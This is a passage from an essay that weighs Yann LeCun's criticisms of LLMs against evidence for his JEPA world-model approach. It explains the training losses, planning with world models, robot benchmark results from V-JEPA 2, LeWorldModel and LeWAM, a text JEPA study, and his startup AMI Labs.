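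He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a New York University colleague who debated "general" intelligence with him in July 2026, had already answered this in a 2023 paper. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson, 2023) argues that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. They tend to have simple structure, and a single method that favours simple explanations can do well on a great many of them. The paper's argument seems stronger to me on this point, although it does not show that LLMs are the right method.

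### What counts as an LLM?

LeCun can reply that Claude and GPT-6 are not the LLMs he was talking about. He told Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs".

This distinction is reasonable, but it does not cover all the systems that have embarrassed him. R1 writes a single long chain of reasoning, one token at a time, with no second network choosing among answers. DeepSeek changed the training, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. R1 still fits the definition of an LLM on LeCun's Harvard slides, a transformer that outputs one text token after another. Tools are a clearer addition, since a calculator or Lean is a separate program, but the LLM controls when to use it and what to do with the result.

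Defining "LLM" narrowly also makes his advice less useful. LeCun may well be right that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and tools. But a student who took his advice in 2024 would have avoided that work too, since it starts with an LLM. And no leading developer now relies on a pure LLM, so the claim that pure LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence is almost impossible to test.

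His more specific claims are easier to judge. At Harvard he said LLMs were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Systems built on LLMs are now very good at mathematics and use tools routinely, but their planning is still uneven. At Brown he predicted that no AI would reach human intelligence in the five years to April 2031, and that "at the very best" we might by then be convinced that we were on a good path to it.

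The strongest evidence against LeCun's main claim would be a model descended from today's LLMs that learned to drive an unfamiliar car, or run an unfamiliar kitchen, after a few hours of practice. He would then have to give up the claim or argue that the model was no longer an LLM.

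## The alternative LeCun proposed: JEPA and world models

LeCun expects the first machine that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen to have a world model, which would let it predict the effects of its actions before taking them. His method for building one, JEPA, comes from the 2022 paper he recommended at VivaTech. A former Meta employee dismissed the world-model work as "vague fluff" to the Financial Times in May 2024, when there was little evidence that a JEPA could plan anything. Researchers have since used JEPAs to control real and simulated robot arms and to represent text. The work is no longer vague, but it is still unclear whether the method can plan more than a few seconds of movement.

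### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA has two main parts, an encoder and a predictor. To train one on video, researchers hide part of each clip. The encoder turns the visible part into a representation, and the predictor uses this to estimate the representation of the hidden part. The encoder then processes the hidden part too, and training adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the result. In symbols, training reduces the loss

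$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(E(x), c) - E(y) \rVert$$

Here *x* is the visible input, *y* is the hidden one, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and *c* is any other information the predictor gets, such as the position of the gap. In a world model, *x* is the camera's current view, *y* is its next view, and *c* is the robot's action.

A network that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf on a tree, an example from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a JEPA learns to keep the information that helps it predict another representation, which is much less than it would need to reconstruct the scene.

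But this also lets the network minimize its loss without learning anything. If the encoder turns every input into the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and the loss is exactly zero. Researchers call this collapse.

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, avoids collapse by using a second encoder to produce the targets. This is a copy of the main encoder whose parameters follow the main encoder's slowly:

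$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\bar{\theta} + (1-m)\theta$$

θ stands for the main encoder's parameters and θ̄ for the copy's. If *m* is 0.999, for example, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder at each step. Training can change the predictions to fit the targets, but it can't directly change the targets to fit the predictions. This works in practice, although the all-zeros solution still has a loss of zero. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that the theory behind it is still poorly understood.

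Their own model, LeWorldModel, penalises collapse directly by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term compares the predicted representation of the next frame with the real one. The second measures how far a batch of representations, *Z*, is from a round, bell-shaped cloud. It projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. If every input has the same representation, each projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. λ sets the penalty's weight.

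*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without the penalty. The researchers trained LeWorldModel on a block-pushing task with and without it, then used a linear formula to estimate the block's position and angle from the model's representations. The formula explained 95% of the variation with the penalty and none without it.

### Planning to pick up a cup

To plan with a world model, a robot needs an image of its goal. The planning software proposes many sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate the final representation each would produce, and chooses the sequence whose result is closest to the representation of the goal.

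Suppose a robot's open gripper is 10 cm above a cup, and the goal image shows the gripper holding the cup at that height. Real representations are long lists of numbers without obvious meanings, 192 of them per frame in LeWorldModel and about 360,000 in V-JEPA 2. This example uses only two, the heights of the gripper and the cup in centimetres above their lowest positions. The arm starts at (10, 0) and the goal is (10, 10). The distance between them is the sum of the differences in the two heights.

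| Proposed actions | Predicted result | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Lower | (0, 0) | 20 |
| Lower, raise | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Lower, close, raise | (10, 10) | 0 |

The software chooses the last sequence. If it planned only one action ahead, it would leave the arm where it was, because lowering the gripper increases the distance from the goal at first.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the software can't try them all. It usually starts with a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best, generates similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action or two, takes a new image and plans again.

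### LLMs and models that generate worlds

An LLM may write out a plan and criticise it, but the basic method doesn't require it to predict the results of several actions and compare them. A JEPA world model does this every time it acts, but it doesn't produce words.

A world model plans several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the predictor, so its errors accumulate, as they do in an LLM. Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, list this among the limitations of V-JEPA 2. LeCun considers the same problem fatal to LLMs. Robots reduce this accumulation of errors by looking again after each action, much as a coding agent runs its program to see whether it works.

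Other developers build world models that generate images or video. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, announced one called Atlas in September 2026. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model works with text, images, video and 3D scenes, and the company wants such models to help robots plan as well as to create imaginary worlds. World Labs released Atlas in November, along with tools for developers, according to its *Research & Insights*. People can look at and explore what Atlas makes, whereas a JEPA predicts only lists of numbers, so the generative approach is better for games and films.

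Planning is slow when a model has to generate video. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, on a robot arm in one laboratory. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 50%, while Cosmos failed every trial of both tasks.

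The result is striking, but it doesn't rule out generative models. As far as the team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, and they had to adapt it themselves. Fu and colleagues also describe a newer system, Fast-WAM, that learns by generating video but skips this step when it controls a robot. LeCun's argument that predicting pixels wastes effort still applies to Fast-WAM's training, but the objection about speed mostly doesn't apply to the system in use.

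### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2 appeared in June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta. Its encoder, with up to a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included the arm's movements. They tested the resulting model, without further training, on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

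They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from the same collection as V-JEPA 2. The table gives the average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
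| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did much better than Octo with far less robot data, which is good evidence for learning from ordinary video first. The individual figures are less reliable. V-JEPA 2 apparently placed the box more often than it grasped it, although placing the box required grasping it. The two tasks had different goals, and 20 trials is a small sample.

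People also did part of the planning. V-JEPA 2 carried out short movements in unfamiliar rooms, but it did not divide tasks into parts itself. For picking and placing, the researchers gave the robot three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. In the comparison with Cosmos, the software planned only one action ahead, so it needed the first image for the reason the cup example shows. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

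### Small models and their blind spots

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, and a single GPU can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks and found that it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival that relies on a large ready-made image encoder. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and moving a jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube. It also did worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that the penalty against collapse forces the representations to vary in more ways than such a simple scene does.

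They also checked whether the model had learned any physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. At least in these simulations, the model had evidently learned that objects don't jump from one place to another.

Two months later, in May 2026, several of the same researchers, including LeCun, warned that a model could pass the standard tests without accurately representing how its world works. They noted that those tests often closely resemble the training data. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) provides a set of simulations in which researchers can change colours, lighting, shapes and physical properties to test whether a model still works in less familiar surroundings.

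Later preprints report basic failures even without such changes. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), researchers trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls, one that moved by itself and one that the model controlled. Its representations had not collapsed, and they partly reflected the position of the first ball, but they did not reflect the position of the controlled ball at all, so the model could not plan reliably. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) similarly reports that representations hardly responded to a robot's actions in a scene where random actions changed only 0.37% of the image at each step.

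These failures expose a weakness in the case for JEPA. LeCun wants the network to discard irrelevant detail, but it learns what to discard during training, and it can learn to discard the object the robot is supposed to move. The penalty against collapse makes the representations vary but doesn't ensure that they are useful.

Researchers have found some remedies. The second preprint includes a repaired model that can plan in the nearly still scene and lets people describe the goal in words instead of supplying an image. *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps adjusting the model while it is in use, which improved planning when the images became noisy or an object changed colour. Both are additions to the original method, similar to those developers have made to LLMs.

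### Longer plans with LeWAM

LeWAM, from October 2026, is the most impressive of the small models. It builds directly on LeWorldModel, though LeCun is not one of its authors. Fu and colleagues trained one network of about 17 million parameters to both predict the results of actions and suggest good ones. Its planner starts from those suggestions instead of random actions, then improves them.

On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, it raised the success rate from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%. On longer tasks, the rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. It also planned about 32 times faster than LeWorldModel.

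The goals in the longer tasks were only 100 steps ahead, or five to ten seconds of recorded movement. The average also combines very different success rates: LeWAM succeeded 82% of the time at moving a cube but only 3.3% at a puzzle with buttons. Most of the other goals were only a second or two away. In one task, hanging up a tool, a robot that did nothing succeeded 22.7% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the world model. On four of the tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time without any planning, just by following suggestions it had learned from recordings. Planning raised the success rate, but much of the success seems to come from imitation.

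On real robots, LeWAM followed its suggestions directly, without planning, and succeeded in 33.3% of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 38.9%. π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that also uses language and needs 13 times as much computation, succeeded in 28.9%. This is a respectable result for such a small network, but it isn't evidence that JEPA planning works outside a simulation.

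LeCun's example of planning was a trip from New York to Paris, which would require planning at several levels of detail. LeWorldModel and LeWAM both leave that kind of planning to future work. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2024 that his programme could take ten years, so it isn't late, but a student who joins now is joining at an early stage.

### A JEPA that reads

LeCun has also begun to challenge LLMs on text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun compared a JEPA of 109 million parameters with LLMs of up to 72 billion. They measured how closely each model's representations of captions matched an image model's representations of the pictures. For each caption and its picture, they found the ten most similar captions and the ten most similar pictures, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those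 pictures.

The JEPA matched about 1.8 out of ten on average. Qwen2.5-72B, the best LLM tested, matched about 1.5. A network of the same size, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, matched 1.1. This network needed about 42 times as many training examples to reach the level of a JEPA trained on a small part of the data.

This does not mean that a small JEPA understands language better than a large LLM, because the test did not require the models to answer questions, reason or write. The JEPA also benefited from training on three different descriptions of each picture, two of them written by an image-captioning system. In a smaller experiment without that system, the score fell by almost half.

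The choice of descriptions mattered more than the use of a JEPA. When Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on two altered copies of one description, it did worse than next-token prediction. But giving pairs of captions to a next-token model barely helped it, so the training method matters too. The study is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what pictures and words have in common. It has little bearing on planning, since its theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions.

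Both teams still needed LLMs to produce language. Balestriero and LeCun used a small Qwen model in their best system for writing captions, and Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos.

### AMI Labs

LeCun has said that he left Meta because its priorities had moved away from his. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes a Wired interview in which he said that Meta had to catch up with other companies on LLMs, "which is not my interest". He told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better" elsewhere. Meta did not invest in his new company, but the two companies were discussing a partnership.

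AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence. Smith (2025) reported that the company aimed to build systems that understand physics, have lasting memory and can plan, abilities that LeCun thinks LLMs lack. In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Oreskovic (2026). Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the medical transcription company Nabla. Capacity reported that Nabla was AMI's first development partner.

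The money shows that investors take LeCun's ideas seriously, but not that the ideas work. Little of the evidence for JEPA comes from AMI. Meta built V-JEPA 2, and researchers based mainly at universities built LeWorldModel and LeWAM. Balestriero and LeCun list AMI among their employers on the text study, but that study involves no robots or planning.

LeCun now stands to gain financially if students take his advice, because AMI needs people who know how to build world models. In 2024 he joked that he was inviting students to compete with him. He added "We're hiring!" when he announced the funding on LinkedIn.
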